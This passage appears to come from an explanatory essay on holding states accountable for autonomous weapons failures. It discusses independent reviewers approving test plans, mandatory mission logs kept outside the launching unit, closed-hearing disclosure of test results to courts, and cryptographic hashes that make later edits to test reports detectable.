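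Outside reviewers would address the conflict of interest more directly. An international body is the least realistic option, because few governments would show foreigners where their weapons fail. An official with security clearance who reports to parliament instead of the defence ministry is more plausible. This reviewer would still depend on the ministry's tests, so their most useful power would be approving the test plan before trials begin. Medical journals similarly require researchers to register clinical trials in advance, which makes unsuccessful trials harder to hide. If the approved plan called for 60 town trials, the ministry could not stop after five without the reviewer knowing.

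Of the proposals, mandatory logs offer the best balance of benefit and burden. The sentence proposed by Utrecht University and its partner asked States only to keep logs, not to show them to anyone, so secrecy was a weak reason to reject it. However, it used "should", which does not create a firm duty, and it set no minimum period and named nobody to keep the records. A stronger rule would require the army to store a copy outside the unit that launched the weapon, and to preserve it automatically whenever someone reports civilian harm. Otherwise, the commander's own staff may be able to delete the best evidence of what the commander did.

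Disclosure to investigators is the hardest to obtain, but States and courts may disagree less than they seem to. Türkiye's statement was about proprietary technology, source code and training data, which a court trying the commander in the bus case could usually do without. The court needs the town results, the conditions of use, the distribution record and the log of one mission. The town results are also sensitive because they reveal a weakness, but judges could read them in a closed hearing and give the public a summary. The judges would have to decide what to black out, because the ministry may be the party at fault.

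Governments could also make later changes to their records detectable while keeping the records secret. A computer can reduce a test report to a short code, called a cryptographic hash. Editing a single figure in the report would produce a completely different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the report from the code. If the ministry lodged the code with a court or an international organisation on the day the testers signed the report, judges could later check that they had received the version the testers signed. This would expose a figure changed from 15% to 2% after the strike, but not one that the testers had falsified before they signed.
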